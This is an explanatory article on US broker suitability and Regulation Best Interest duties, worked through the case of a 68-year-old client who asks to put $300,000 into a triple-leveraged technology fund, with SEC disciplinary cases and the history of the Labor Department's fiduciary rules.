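# Suitability and best-interest duties when a client wants an unwise investment

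## Brokers, advisers and the orders clients give

Suitability and best-interest duties are legal obligations on financial professionals who recommend investments to clients. Generally, the professional must have good grounds for believing that a recommended investment fits the client, and stricter versions also forbid professionals from putting their own earnings first. Most of these duties begin with a recommendation, so a client who asks for an investment that nobody recommended can usually have it, even if the people taking the order think it's a bad idea. In 2026 several large retail brokers began letting customers connect AI agents that place trades on instruction, which raises the question of what such an agent owes a user who asks for something unwise.

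The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the US federal agency that writes and enforces the rules for securities markets. Most US brokers must also join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit regulated by the SEC, and follow its rules. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat their clients.

### What each kind of firm does

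A broker-dealer, or broker for short, executes trades. The firm acts as a broker when it trades for clients and as a dealer when it trades its own securities for its own benefit, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI)* explains. Many brokers also recommend investments, traditionally one transaction at a time, and have no general duty to monitor a client's finances afterwards.

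An investment adviser sells the advice itself. US law defines advisers in part as people in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. Read literally, that covers many brokers, who were already giving their customers investment advice when Congress passed the Investment Advisers Act in 1940. Congress therefore included an exclusion, which the SEC interpreted in the Federal Register (2019). A broker stays outside the Act only if its advice is "solely incidental" to its brokerage business and it receives no special compensation for that advice. Advisers typically manage a whole portfolio over years. The Congressional Research Service counted about 9,000 SEC-registered advisers in 2005 and more than 13,000 in 2018, while registered brokers fell from over 6,000 to under 4,000.

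An execution-only service carries out only the client's explicit instructions. LexisNexis' *Execution-only meaning* describes it, for the UK, as a service without advice, personal recommendation or discretion. The FCA's definition, which the consultancy Comsure quotes, is narrower because it also excludes trades subject to the appropriateness rules, which require checks on whether a client understands a complex product. A UK firm can therefore give no advice and still fall outside the FCA's definition. American firms tend to call this kind of service "self-directed". Cash App's *Customer Relationship Summary*, for example, states that its brokerage arm provides no financial advice or recommendations.

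Under the rules and interpretations the SEC (2019) adopted, a broker must act in a retail client's best interest when making a recommendation, while an adviser owes the client a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty throughout the relationship.

Clients often cannot tell whether they are dealing with a broker or an adviser. Some professionals are registered as both and switch between the roles, and brokers have used dozens of job titles, including "financial advisor". RAND's 2008 study *Investment Advisers and Broker-Dealers* found that many of the investors surveyed did not understand the main distinctions between the two. The study predates the requirement that US firms give every retail client a short summary of their services, fees and conflicts. But the summary only helps clients who read it, and a client who mistakes a broker who only takes orders for an adviser may believe that someone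 has checked an order when nobody has.

### How they earn their money

A traditional broker charges a commission on each trade. *Which Financial Professional is Best for You?*, which Schock wrote before June 2020 while running the SEC's investor education office, gives the example of $50 to $100 on a $5,000 purchase. A broker that sells securities it owns instead earns a markup by charging more than the market price. Some mutual funds and annuities carry a load, a sales charge that the client pays when buying or redeeming.

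Advisers usually charge a percentage of the assets in the account. In Schock's example, a client with $50,000 pays 1.5 percent, or $750 a year, and clients with larger accounts tend to pay a lower rate. Clients owe the fee whether or not they trade. An advisory account can therefore cost more than a brokerage account for someone who buys and holds, but less for someone who trades a lot, according to FINRA's *Brokerage and Advisory Accounts* (2026).

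Many online brokers now charge no commission on share trades. The typical commission fell from about $200 a trade in the 1980s to $40 in the 1990s and then to zero. These brokers have earned a large part of their income from payment for order flow. The broker sends a customer's order to a wholesaler, a trading firm that fills it from its own inventory and earns the spread between its buying and selling prices. The wholesaler then pays the broker a rebate for the order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Payment for Order Flow (PFOF) and Broker-Dealer Regulation* (2024), the rebate is generally a fraction of a cent, yet the twelve largest US brokerages together earned $3.8 billion this way in 2021. Robinhood, an app-based broker, took in $974 million, about half its revenue.

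There is still dispute over whether worse prices cancel out what customers save in commissions. A 2022 study that placed 85,000 simultaneous orders with five brokers found no apparent harm to prices. But an analysis cited in the SEC's 2020 case against Robinhood put the loss at $5 per order for orders above 100 shares and $15 for those above 500, both well below the old $40 commission. Payment for order flow remains legal in the United States. The UK banned it more than a decade ago, but the FCA is now reviewing its position, according to the City AM opinion piece *Banning payment for order flow is an EU blunder*. The European Union's ban has taken effect, and Vester, Born and colleagues (2026), in *BaFin outlines key dos and don’ts for neobrokers after the PFOF ban*, describe the guidance that Germany's regulator issued to app-based brokers in July.

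When a client is set on an unwise purchase, what triggers the firm's payment matters more than the price of execution. A firm that receives commissions or order-flow payments earns them when the client trades, and it earns as much from a foolish order as from a sensible one. An adviser who charges an asset-based fee earns less if the client's account shrinks, and so shares a little of the loss, but also has a reason to discourage the client from moving money elsewhere.

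### A client with a request

Suppose a 68-year-old client has $500,000 in savings and withdraws $25,000, or 5 percent, a year. The client asks to put $300,000 of the savings into a fund that triples the daily move of a technology share index.

Leveraged funds, which aim to multiply an index's daily return, are popular. Direxion, a US fund company, runs one that targets 300 percent of the daily performance of the Technology Select Sector Index, whose largest holdings include Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft. It held about $5.2 billion in July 2026, according to Pensions & Investments' *TECL*. A fund with the same design for the Nasdaq-100 index held $34.7 billion that September, according to Pensions & Investments' *TQQQ*. Both are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), so anyone with an ordinary brokerage account can normally buy their shares during the trading day.

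The word "daily" in the fund's aim is easy to miss. The fund resets its leverage every day so that the next day's return will again be three times the index's. Over longer periods, these daily returns compound, and the total can end up far from three times the index's return. The SEC staff bulletin *Leveraged and Inverse ETFs* illustrates this with a fund that doubles the index's daily move. The index starts at 1,000, falls 10 percent to 900, then rises 10 percent to 990. The fund falls 20 percent to 800, then rises 20 percent to 960. It meets its target on both days but loses 4 percent overall, while the index loses 1 percent.

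If an index falls by a fraction *r* one day and rises by *r* the next, it ends at (1 − *r*)(1 + *r*) = 1 − *r*² of its starting value. A fund that multiplies the index's daily return by *k* ends at 1 − *k*²*r*². A tripling fund therefore loses 9*r*², which is 9 percent in the SEC's example. Compounding hurts the holder when the market swings back and forth, but helps when it moves steadily in one direction. Two successive rises of 10 percent lift the index by 21 percent and the tripling fund by 69 percent, which is more than three times as much.

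FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 09-31*, from 2009, describes a fund that tripled the daily return of an index of financial companies. Between December 2008 and April 2009, the index gained around 8 percent while the fund fell 53 percent. But Direxion's technology fund returned about 45 percent a year after charges over the ten years to October 2026, so a client attracted by its record is responding to real gains.

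The fund gained 162 percent in the twelve months to 30 June 2026, enough to turn $300,000 into roughly $787,000. By Direxion's figures, its share price fell from $183.38 on 16 July to $103.04 on 25 November. Someone who invested $300,000 at the July price would have had about $169,000 left. The loss of about $131,000 equals more than five years of this client's withdrawals. Direxion warns that its leveraged funds do not suit all investors and that only people who understand the risk and actively manage their holdings should use them.

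### Who decides

The same $300,000 can reach the same fund by several routes, and the client's share in the decision grows from one to the next.

At one end are discretionary accounts, in which the professional may trade without asking the client each time. If the fund is in such an account, the professional chose it. *How to Open a Brokerage Account*, from the SEC, explains that a brokerage client must first give this authority in writing. The extent of the authority affects a broker's legal status. According to SEC guidance reproduced by the broker Interactive Brokers, a broker with unlimited discretion is making investment decisions rather than giving incidental advice, so it falls outside the exclusion from the Advisers Act. The SEC treats discretion differently when it is limited in time or scope, as when a broker may choose the best moment in the day to fill an order the client has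 already decided on.

More commonly, the professional recommends an investment and the client accepts. Suppose a broker calls and suggests the technology fund, and the client agrees. The client could have refused, but the idea, the choice of product and perhaps the amount came from the broker, and the client may have agreed mainly out of trust.

A client may instead reject the professional's recommendation, say a mixture of bonds and a broad share fund, and order the technology fund. This person is an "insistent client" in British practice. The firm has already assessed the client's position, and the order contradicts its advice. It can carry out the order, perhaps after a warning, or decline the business.

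At one extreme, the client buys an investment without asking anyone for advice. They open an app, enter a fund's name and an amount, and submit the order. US brokers call this an unsolicited order. The firm may well know the client's age, income and net worth, because brokers routinely ask for them when someone opens an account, but no one at the firm has offered an opinion on this purchase.

A single conversation can move from one of these situations to another. If a client calls to place an order and then asks what the broker thinks of it, the broker may reply with a recommendation and so take on the duties that come with one.

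### What the client says, wants and needs

A professional who wants to serve this client still has to decide what that means. The most literal answer is to follow the client's instruction and buy $300,000 of the fund. This answer is clear, and it leaves the decision with the person whose money it is.

The client presumably has a goal, though, that the request does not reveal. They may be afraid of outliving their savings and hope that a few good years will fix the problem. They may live comfortably on a pension and want to leave a large sum to a grandchild. Or they may enjoy a bet on technology shares, with no further purpose. The fund could be a poor way to make savings last, a defensible way to build an inheritance, and exactly what a client who enjoys the bet wants.

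The client's circumstances also matter, whatever the client hopes for. At 68, the client has less time than a 30-year-old to recover from a large loss, and withdrawing $25,000 a year may mean having to sell at low prices. The $200,000 outside the fund would cover eight years of withdrawals if it earned nothing and there were no inflation. Other facts, such as a pension, a house without a mortgage, a spouse's income or poor health, could change this assessment considerably.

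The forms that clients fill in mix goals and circumstances. The SEC bulletin tells new customers to expect questions about, among other things, their investment objectives and risk tolerance, which only they can supply, and their income, net worth and liquidity needs (how soon they will need cash), which an outsider could check against documents. A client can truthfully tick "speculation" as an objective and still need $25,000 by next December. Risk tolerance is harder to classify, because people use the phrase both for how much loss a client is willing to bear and for how much they can afford.

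## Suitability: matching a recommendation to the client

American brokers have had some duty to check their recommendations against a client's circumstances since the late 1930s. In a 1939 case against the firm Duker & Duker, the SEC reasoned that a dealer who does business with the public implicitly promises to treat customers fairly. Lawyers later called this the "shingle theory" because a broker makes the promise by hanging out a shingle, an old word for a business sign. A broker who treats a customer unfairly has broken the promise and may have committed fraud.

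The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokers' self-regulatory body before FINRA, adopted a suitability rule the same year. In the 1980s, the rule required a broker who recommended a security to have reasonable grounds for believing that it suited the customer, based on "the facts, if any, disclosed by such customer" about other holdings, finances and needs. The words "if any" allowed a broker to rely on whatever the customer volunteered. From January 1991, the NASD required brokers to ask for this information, as the SEC (1996) noted in a court brief.

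At first only the NASD enforced the suitability rule, as a matter of professional ethics. In 1978 a federal appeals court held that an unsuitable recommendation had also violated the SEC's main antifraud rule. Unlike a disciplinary case for unsuitability, however, a fraud claim requires proof that the broker acted knowingly or recklessly.

The NASD became part of FINRA in 2007. FINRA Rule 2111 replaced the NASD's suitability rule on 9 July 2012, after firms had asked for more time to prepare, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 11-25*. The new rule kept the core of the old one and added three explicit obligations that had previously appeared mostly in case law, as FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 12-25* (2012) explains.

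Since 30 June 2020, Rule 2111 has not applied to recommendations covered by Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI), the SEC's stricter rule for brokers who advise retail clients. It still applies to all other recommendations, according to the law firm Burr & Forman's summary, *FINRA Amends Rules to Comply with Reg. BI*. An example would be a recommendation to a company investing its spare cash. Large institutions can release the broker from part of the duty. If a client with at least $50 million in assets can evaluate investment risks and affirms that it is exercising its own judgment, the broker need not assess whether the recommendation fits that client.

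A broker's recommendation to the 68-year-old who wants the triple-leveraged technology fund would therefore fall under Reg BI today. But suitability is still the minimum. FINRA stopped applying its own suitability rule to retail recommendations to avoid duplication, reasoning that any broker who meets the best-interest standard also meets the suitability standard.

### Understanding the product

Under FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, a broker must have "a reasonable basis to believe" that a recommended transaction or investment strategy is suitable for the customer. The broker forms that belief from information gathered through reasonable diligence. "Strategy" is meant broadly and includes borrowing to buy shares, day trading, and holding an investment on the broker's explicit advice.

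Whether a recommendation violates the suitability duty depends on whether it was suitable when the broker made it, not on whether it later made or lost money.

Reasonable-basis suitability concerns the product itself. The broker must investigate the investment well enough to understand its risks and rewards, and reasonably conclude that it suits at least some investors. A broker who recommends a product without understanding it breaks the rule even if the product would suit many people. According to FINRA's FAQ about the rule, a broker cannot rely solely on the firm's approval of the product. A broker may generally rely on the firm's fair explanation of the risks, but a broker who is still unsure must inquire further before recommending the product.

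For the technology fund, the broker would need to understand how daily compounding affects an investor who holds the fund for more than a day. Suppose the index falls 10 percent on Monday, from 1,000 to 900. It must then rise 11.1 percent on Tuesday to return to 1,000. The fund falls 30 percent on Monday, reducing the client's $300,000 to $210,000, and rises 33.3 percent on Tuesday, to $280,000. The index is back at 1,000, but the client has lost $20,000, or 6.7 percent.

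In general, if the index falls by a fraction *r* and then recovers fully the next day, a tripling fund ends at

(1 − 3*r*) × (1 + 3*r*/(1 − *r*)) = 1 − 6*r*²/(1 − *r*)

of its starting value. Falls of 10 percent in a day are rare, and for a fall of 2 percent the loss is only about 0.24 percent. But small losses accumulate. If the index fell 2 percent and recovered fifty times in a row, over 100 trading days, it would end where it began and the fund would have lost about 11.5 percent before fees.

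A broker who tells clients that the fund triples the index's return over a year has misunderstood it, so the broker fails the reasonable-basis test with every client. Someone who understands the fund could reasonably conclude that it suits some people, such as an experienced trader who holds it for a day or two and can afford to lose the money.

### Knowing the client

Customer-specific suitability requires the broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation fits this particular client. The broker judges this against the client's investment profile. Rule 2111 lists nine factors:

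- age
- other investments
- financial situation and needs
- tax status
- investment objectives
- investment experience
- time horizon
- liquidity needs
- risk tolerance

The profile also includes anything else the client discloses in connection with the recommendation. Age, experience, time horizon, liquidity needs and risk tolerance were new to the list in 2012, although regulators had considered age and experience in disciplinary opinions long before.

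The factors don't have equal weight in every case, and a firm that decides not to ask about one must document why it is irrelevant. Liquidity needs, for example, may matter little for a client who will hold only easily sold securities. But an investment that is easy to sell can still be unsuitable. The client could sell the technology fund within minutes, though possibly at a large loss.

FINRA defines risk tolerance as a customer's "ability and willingness" to lose some or all of an investment in exchange for a chance of greater returns. A client who is willing to risk the rent money but can't afford to lose it therefore has a low risk tolerance under this definition, even if they report a high one. Under a separate provision of FINRA's suitability rule, a broker may not recommend an investment without a reasonable basis for believing that the client can meet the financial commitment.

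A broker who knows a client's whole portfolio may judge a recommendation by how it fits that portfolio, if the client agrees. A client may also keep one account for safe investments and another for speculation, each with its own profile. The firm should then have evidence that the client intended this, and it cannot use the speculative account's profile to justify a risky recommendation for the safe account.

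Assessing suitability depends on what the client tells the broker, but some clients withhold information. Asking for it is ordinarily enough to count as reasonable diligence. If the client declines to answer, the FINRA guidance forbids the broker from making assumptions about the missing information. The broker may still make a recommendation if the remaining information gives a reasonable basis for it. For example, if the 68-year-old refuses to discuss assets held elsewhere, the broker cannot recommend the technology fund on the assumption that another bank holds a million dollars more, but could probably still recommend a money market fund.

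When a client's goals seem inconsistent, the firm should find out what the client means and decide how to handle the difference. For example, a client who ticks both "preservation of capital" and "speculation" may want to keep most of the money safe and bet with a small amount, which would be coherent.

Brokers may generally rely on a client's answers unless there are warning signs that they are inaccurate. Answers to confusing or misleading questions can also be unreliable. If a client shows clear signs of diminished capacity, such as repeatedly forgetting what the fund is or how much they have saved, the broker may not be able to rely on the client's answers alone. FINRA's guidance on this point does not specify what else the broker should consult, so much depends on the circumstances and the firm's procedures.

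### Too many trades

A broker can also harm a client through a long series of trades that would each be reasonable on their own. Quantitative suitability requires the broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a series of recommended trades is not excessive for the client. This mainly guards against churning, in which a broker trades a client's account heavily to generate commissions.

Regulators use two measures. The turnover rate is the total cost of purchases over a period divided by the account's average equity (the value of the investments minus any loans), expressed as an annual figure. The cost-to-equity ratio is the year's commissions and other expenses divided by the same average equity. This is the return the account must earn for the client to break even.

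Suppose an account averages $100,000 over a year. The broker recommends $600,000 of purchases, and the client pays $20,000 in commissions, margin interest and other costs. The turnover rate is $600,000 / $100,000 = 6, so the broker has in effect replaced the whole portfolio every two months. The cost-to-equity ratio is $20,000 / $100,000, or 20 percent, so the investments have to gain 20 percent for the client to break even.

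No single number proves that trading was excessive. According to the FINRA FAQ, disciplinary bodies have found liability at turnover rates between three and five, and a rate above six creates a presumption of excessive trading. The FAQ also cites a case in which a cost-to-equity ratio of 8.7 percent was enough to indicate excessive trading, and it treats ratios above 12 percent as very strong evidence. The costs of the account in the example would strongly suggest excessive trading, and its turnover rate would be right at the threshold for the presumption.

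In the SEC case *In the Matter of the Application of Daniel Richard Howard* (2002), the client was 85, in poor health and looking for extra income to pay medical bills. Over ten months, Howard's recommendations produced an annualized turnover rate of about 8.5 and a cost-to-equity ratio of 54 percent. Howard had the client buy 2,000 shares of one company in early March 1996, sell them all on 27 March, and start buying the same shares again in June. Such "in-and-out" trading is itself a strong sign of excessive trading.

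Excessive trading can also involve ordinary products. In a 1999 opinion on the broker Rizek, the SEC described a client who wanted bonds because he thought they were safe. His account averaged $84,699 in equity, and the broker made more than $2.5 million of transactions in it. Trading costs and interest took about a third of the account's equity each year.

Until 2020, quantitative suitability applied only if the broker controlled the account. The broker had control if they had written authority to trade without asking, or if the client routinely followed their advice because the client could not evaluate it. A broker who had recommended far too many trades could therefore argue that the client had understood the advice and made each decision independently.

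The Federal Register (2020) published FINRA's proposal to remove the requirement that a broker control the client's account, and the change took effect that June. The current rule depends only on whether the broker recommended the trades and whether, taken together, they were excessive for the client. FINRA's FAQ answer on quantitative suitability still refers to a broker with "actual or de facto control", so readers could easily miss the change.

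### When the client wants to speculate

Brokers accused of making unsuitable recommendations have often replied that the client wanted the investment. The SEC, which hears brokers' appeals of disciplinary sanctions, has rejected this defense for decades. In its 1992 opinion on John M. Reynolds, it held that a broker must not recommend trades inconsistent with a client's financial situation, even if the client wants to trade aggressively.

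The broker Clinton Hugh Holland had a stronger defense than most. His client was a retired widow in her eighties who met him about twice a month and took an active part in her affairs. Her account form listed four levels of risk, with the middle two, "good quality" and "speculative", marked. According to Holland, she also agreed in 1987 to put a quarter of her assets into speculation.

Over the next two and a half years, Holland recommended 11 securities that the NASD found unsuitable, at a total cost of about $256,000. His firm had underwritten all of them, meaning it had helped the companies sell them to investors. Several of the offering documents included a warning that the investment was only for people who could afford to lose everything. When a conservator took over the client's affairs and closed the account in 1991, these investments had about $17,000 in realized profits and $128,000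 in unrealized losses.

Holland argued that the widow did not need the account to pay her living expenses and had no heirs. The SEC answered in 1995 that she might come to need the money, given her age and her lack of supplemental health insurance. She had also told Holland that she strongly wished to leave as much as possible to her church and to charity. When the SEC later defended its decision in court, it said that her willingness to make some speculative investments did not give him "carte blanche" to recommend any speculative security. The appeals court upheld the decision. The SEC had weighed one of her wishes against another, and the wish to leave money to charity was more definite.

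The client's supposed wishes were much more doubtful in the SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Jack H. Stein* (2003). Stein's client was a widowed hospital social worker in her late fifties with an income of $25,000 and a net worth of $100,000. Her account form listed income as her objective until Stein added "spec" by hand. By the end of 1995, he had put 90 percent of her portfolio into speculative securities, mostly oil, gas and gold shares, and had her borrow to buy more. Commissions and margin interest came to about $39,000 on an account worth $78,000 when she brought it to him.

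Stein said that his client had actively sought growth and speculation, and that she was far richer than her forms suggested because she was hiding assets from the tax authorities. The SEC replied that a broker must make recommendations from the information the client has supplied, "not on the basis of guesswork". It said that even if she had understood and wanted the investments, his recommendations had to be consistent with her financial situation and needs. The SEC upheld a $25,000 fine and a three-month suspension.

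The SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of James B. Chase* (2003) tests the principle most directly. Chase's client was a 24-year-old college student with almost no income and no investment experience. She had received about $436,000 in securities from a court settlement, essentially everything she owned, and was spending it quickly. Chase said he told her she had to either stop withdrawing money or change her objectives from income to growth and speculation, and that she chose to change them.

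The client's account held about $309,000 in March 1996. By May, Chase had moved the entire account into the shares of one company, a start-up that had one new product and had never made an operating profit. He then recommended that she borrow to buy more. When she closed the account in February 1997, she had $104,110 left after her debt.

It was doubtful whether the student had ever agreed to speculate, since the new account form was in Chase's handwriting and overstated her wealth. But on appeal, the NASD found a violation without settling that question, and so did the SEC. The SEC assumed for the sake of argument that she wanted the shares and had changed her objectives, but held that a client's objectives are only one factor. Her finances and needs had not changed, and she couldn't afford to lose the money. Telling her about the risks was not enough either, because a broker must be satisfied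 that the client understands the risks and can take them.

The SEC also quoted an earlier opinion about a client of limited means. The broker had a duty to advise her against pursuing growth as far as it conflicted with her acknowledged needs, however willing or "even eager" she was to pursue it. On this view, a broker who gives advice may have to tell the client something unwelcome.

FINRA also cites the SEC's opinion *In the Matter of the Application of Dane S. Faber* (2004) for the rule that a client's agreement does not make a recommendation suitable. The opinion is weaker evidence about clients who want risk, because Faber's client had asked for bonds. Faber sold the bonds to buy shares in an internet gambling company with no revenue, after telling her she could triple her money.

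None of these opinions bans speculation. The SEC acknowledged that putting "a certain amount" of the student's money into riskier investments might have been justified. But it has never set a safe percentage, and even a small investment can be unsuitable. In a 1993 case, it found that a broker should not have recommended a $2,300 investment in a loss-making company to a 75-year-old widow worth no more than $35,000, even though she was interested in speculative securities.

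The brokers in these cases also had their own reasons to favor the investments, such as commissions or shares that their firms wanted to sell. FINRA counts this as a separate failing, because the case law on suitability prohibits brokers from putting their own interests ahead of the client's. This prohibition doesn't require a broker to recommend the cheapest product. A broker with no conflict of interest could still violate the suitability rule by endorsing a client's bad idea.

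### The 68-year-old and the technology fund

Suppose the 68-year-old asks a broker about the technology fund, and the broker replies that putting $300,000 into it is a good plan. The client ticked "speculation" on the account form and says they can live with large losses. The broker understands how the daily reset works, so the recommendation passes the reasonable-basis test.

The purchase very likely fails the customer-specific test because it would put 60 percent of the client's savings into one volatile fund. A loss like the one from July to November 2026 would be about $131,000 and leave the client with $369,000. Withdrawals of $25,000 a year would then take 6.8 percent of the client's savings instead of 5 percent, and the client has little time to recover. The client is willing to take the risk but, on these facts, does not seem able to bear the loss.

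The case for the recommendation would be stronger if a good pension covered the client's living expenses and the withdrawals paid for holidays. Suitability still wouldn't be certain, because Holland's client did not rely on her account for living expenses either. The broker would have to ask about future medical costs and any inheritance the client hoped to leave.

The amount invested matters too. With $15,000 in the fund, a total loss would cost the client 3 percent of their savings, or about seven months of withdrawals. A broker could more easily defend recommending an investment of that size to a client who understood the fund and wanted to speculate a little, though the 1993 case is a warning against relying on the percentage alone.

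The broker can't solve the problem by recommending frequent trades in the fund, even though its design might suggest them. If the client sold and rebought the $300,000 position every month on the broker's advice, purchases would total $3.6 million a year. In an account averaging $500,000, that is a turnover rate of 7.2, above the level at which regulators presume trading is excessive. With no commissions, the cost-to-equity ratio might be low, which would help the broker's case, but the broker would still have to explain why a retiree needed so much trading.

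The simplest way for the broker to comply is not to recommend the fund. Stein and Reynolds had a duty not to make unsuitable recommendations, and the rule does not require a broker to stop a client who orders the fund without a recommendation. However, the order must actually be the client's own idea. Some trade confirmations in Chase's case listed the student's purchases as "unsolicited", but Chase admitted that he had recommended every one of them.

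## Regulation Best Interest and what it added

A recommendation can pass every suitability test and still be worse for the client than another the broker could have made. Suppose a broker offers two funds that hold mostly the same shares. One has no sales charge and costs 0.5 percent a year. The other charges 5 percent upfront, most of which goes to the broker and the firm, and 1 percent a year. If the shares return 6 percent a year before costs, $100,000 grows over ten years to about $170,800 in the cheaper fund and about $154,700 in the more expensive one. Both funds may fit the client's age, goals and risk tolerance, so a broker who only has to recommend something suitable can recommend the more expensive one and earn more.

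Case law on suitability forbade brokers to put their own interests ahead of the client's, but FINRA's rule did not explicitly include this prohibition. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, complained that FINRA had seldom enforced the principle, and mostly against brokers who sold a needlessly expensive share class of a mutual fund. The complaint appears in *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), the release in which the SEC adopted and explained its new rule.

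### From Dodd-Frank to Reg BI

Congress took up the problem in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the financial crisis. Section 913 ordered the SEC to study the standards for brokers and advisers. Subsection (f) let the SEC write rules on the standard of care for brokers who advise retail clients. Subsection (g) let it hold brokers to the same standard as advisers, with a duty to act in the client's best interest "without regard to" their own financial interest. In January 2011 the SEC's staff recommended the common standard, but the agency didn't propose a rule for another seven years.

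The Labor Department acted sooner. It oversees retirement savings under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which prohibits conflicts of interest except those an exemption permits, while securities law generally starts with disclosure. In April 2016 the department widened its definition of a fiduciary to cover many brokers who gave advice on workplace plans and individual retirement accounts. Without an exemption, the change would have barred those brokers from earning commissions on that advice. The main exemption let them keep their commissions if the firm promised in a written contract to give advice in the investor's best interest, charge only reasonable amounts and avoid misleading statements about fees and conflicts.

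A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in March 2018, while firms were still phasing it in. The SEC proposed Reg BI a month later and received more than 6,000 comment letters. It adopted Reg BI on 5 June 2019 under subsection (f), after rejecting both the adviser's fiduciary duty and a new common standard for brokers and advisers. The SEC argued that either one would push firms away from commission accounts, which often cost less for clients who buy and hold.

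The Labor Department tried again in April 2024 with a rule that would have made many brokers and insurance agents fiduciaries. Two federal courts in Texas suspended it that July. The department then told the appeals court that it would no longer defend the rule, according to Haynes Boone's *DOL To End Its Defense of the 2024 Retirement Security Fiduciary Rule* (2025). In March 2026, both trial courts vacated the rule on unopposed motions, as recorded in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Order and Final Judgment* (2026) and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order and Final Judgment* (2026).

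The department has since gone back to an older five-part test, under which someone is a fiduciary if they regularly give investment advice tailored to the saver or plan, with a mutual understanding that it will be a primary basis for decisions. A broker who advises a client once about moving retirement savings can fall outside the test because the advice isn't regular. The department announced in *US Department of Labor restores long-standing investment advice rule* (2026) that it had no current plans to write another rule and would leave the oversight of brokers to the SEC and the states. Reg BI is therefore the main federal standard for most brokers' advice to individuals, including much of their advice on retirement savings.

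### The four obligations

A broker who makes a recommendation to a retail client must act in the client's best interest at that time and must not put the broker's or the firm's interest first. *Regulation best interest* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022) sets out four narrower obligations that the broker and the firm must satisfy to meet this general duty. Failing any one of them violates the rule. Unlike in a fraud case, the SEC does not have to prove that the broker acted knowingly or recklessly.

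Under the disclosure obligation, the broker must explain in writing, before or at the time of the recommendation, that they are acting as a broker, what the client will pay, what services the firm provides and what limits there are on the products it recommends. The disclosure must also include the material facts about conflicts of interest. A conflict is any interest that might incline a broker, "consciously or unconsciously", to give advice that is not disinterested. For example, a firm that recommends only its own funds must tell the client so.

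Disclosure alone does not satisfy Reg BI. The care obligation carries over the three suitability tests in stronger terms:

- The broker must understand the risks, rewards and costs of the recommendation and reasonably believe that it could be in the best interest of at least some retail clients.
- The broker must reasonably believe that it is in this client's best interest, given the client's investment profile, and that it does not put the broker's interest first.
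- A series of recommended trades must not be excessive, and must be in the client's best interest when taken together.

Regulation Best Interest defines a customer's investment profile using the same nine factors as FINRA's suitability rule. The SEC's 2018 proposal required brokers to exercise "prudence", but the agency dropped the word after firms objected that it came from ERISA and trust law and would cause confusion. The SEC maintained that the deletion did not change the substance of the requirement.

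The conflict of interest obligation requires the firm to write and enforce policies for dealing with conflicts. The firm must disclose or eliminate every conflict associated with a recommendation. If an incentive could lead an individual broker to put the firm or themselves ahead of the client, the firm must also mitigate it, meaning reduce its effect, for instance by paying brokers the same commission on all comparable funds. A firm with a limited menu of products must also prevent that limit from leading to recommendations that favor the firm over the client.

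The firm must eliminate sales contests, quotas, bonuses and non-cash rewards based on sales of specific securities, or specific types of securities, within a limited period. A free holiday for whoever sells the most units of one fund in October would break the rule. The ban would not cover an annual bonus based on a broker's total revenue, but the firm would still have to disclose and mitigate the conflict it creates.

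The compliance obligation requires firms to have and enforce written policies and procedures for complying with the rest of the rule. The SEC can therefore charge a firm over its procedures as well as over what its brokers told clients.

### What changed from suitability

Much of this was already good practice, and some of it was already law in a vaguer form. The main changes are these:

| | Suitability | Reg BI |
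|---|---|---|
| Cost | Relevant under guidance and case law | Brokers must consider it in every recommendation |
| Alternatives | Relevant in some cases, especially for fund share classes | Brokers should weigh those reasonably available at the firm |
| Broker's own interest | Case law forbids putting it ahead of the client's | The rule's text forbids it |
| Incentives for individual brokers | Regulators relied mostly on disclosure | Firms must mitigate them and end some sales contests |
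| Excessive trading | Until 2020, applied only if the broker controlled the account | Applies whoever controls the account |

Reg BI also covers recommendations about which type of account to open and whether to move savings out of a workplace retirement plan. These decisions can matter more than the choice of any one fund because they determine what a client pays for years afterward.

The SEC's proposal mentioned only risks and rewards, and the SEC later added cost to the text. Brokers still don't have to recommend the cheapest product. The SEC compared the duty to "best execution", which requires a broker to seek the most favorable terms reasonably available for a client's trade and treats price as one of several considerations. A broker could recommend the more expensive of the two funds at the start of this section if it offered something this client needed. If the funds differ only in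 their charges and in what they pay the broker, the broker could say little in favor of the more expensive one.

The rule's text doesn't mention alternatives, but the SEC derives a duty to consider them from the words "reasonable basis to believe". It reasons that a broker can hardly know that a product is in the client's best interest without comparing it with others. Brokers need not look at every possible product or at products their firm doesn't sell, and they need not identify a single best one. But even if the firm sells few products, the broker should not recommend any that isn't in the client's best interest.

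Firms have found the concept of reasonable alternatives hard to apply. In May 2025 a senior FINRA lawyer listed it among four areas that still caused trouble, along with account recommendations, documentation and conflicts. ThinkAdvisor's *Five Years In, Reg BI Is Still Unclear to BDs* (2025) quotes a securities lawyer who said many firms still had questions about what the concept "really means".

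SEC staff issued a bulletin on the care obligation, dated 20 April 2023, which FINRA includes in the guidance on its *SEC Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI)* page. The staff advised brokers to consider alternatives before settling on a product and to give extra scrutiny to complex or risky products, including leveraged funds. For those products, they suggested asking whether something simpler, safer or cheaper would achieve the same objective. The bulletin gives the staff's views and doesn't have the force of a rule.

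### Why "best interest" has no definition

Many commenters asked the SEC to define "best interest". Some wanted brokers to recommend the best product available. A majority of the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee wanted brokers to recommend what they reasonably believed to be the best available options, but accepted that there would often be more than one.

The SEC declined to define "best interest" in the rule because clients differ, markets change, and it saw no bright line that would separate good recommendations from bad ones in every case. It also noted that the adviser's fiduciary duty has no such definition and, in its view, has worked well for decades. Regulators instead judge whether the broker met the rule's four obligations, given the facts at the time of the recommendation. This leaves brokers unsure what the rule allows, but makes it harder to evade with a product designed to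 fit the wording.

The dispute over the phrase "without regard to" lasted longer. Consumer groups wanted the SEC to adopt it from section 913(g), so that brokers would have to set aside their own interests entirely. The SEC chose "without placing ... ahead", which critics said would let brokers pursue their own interests as long as these did not come first.

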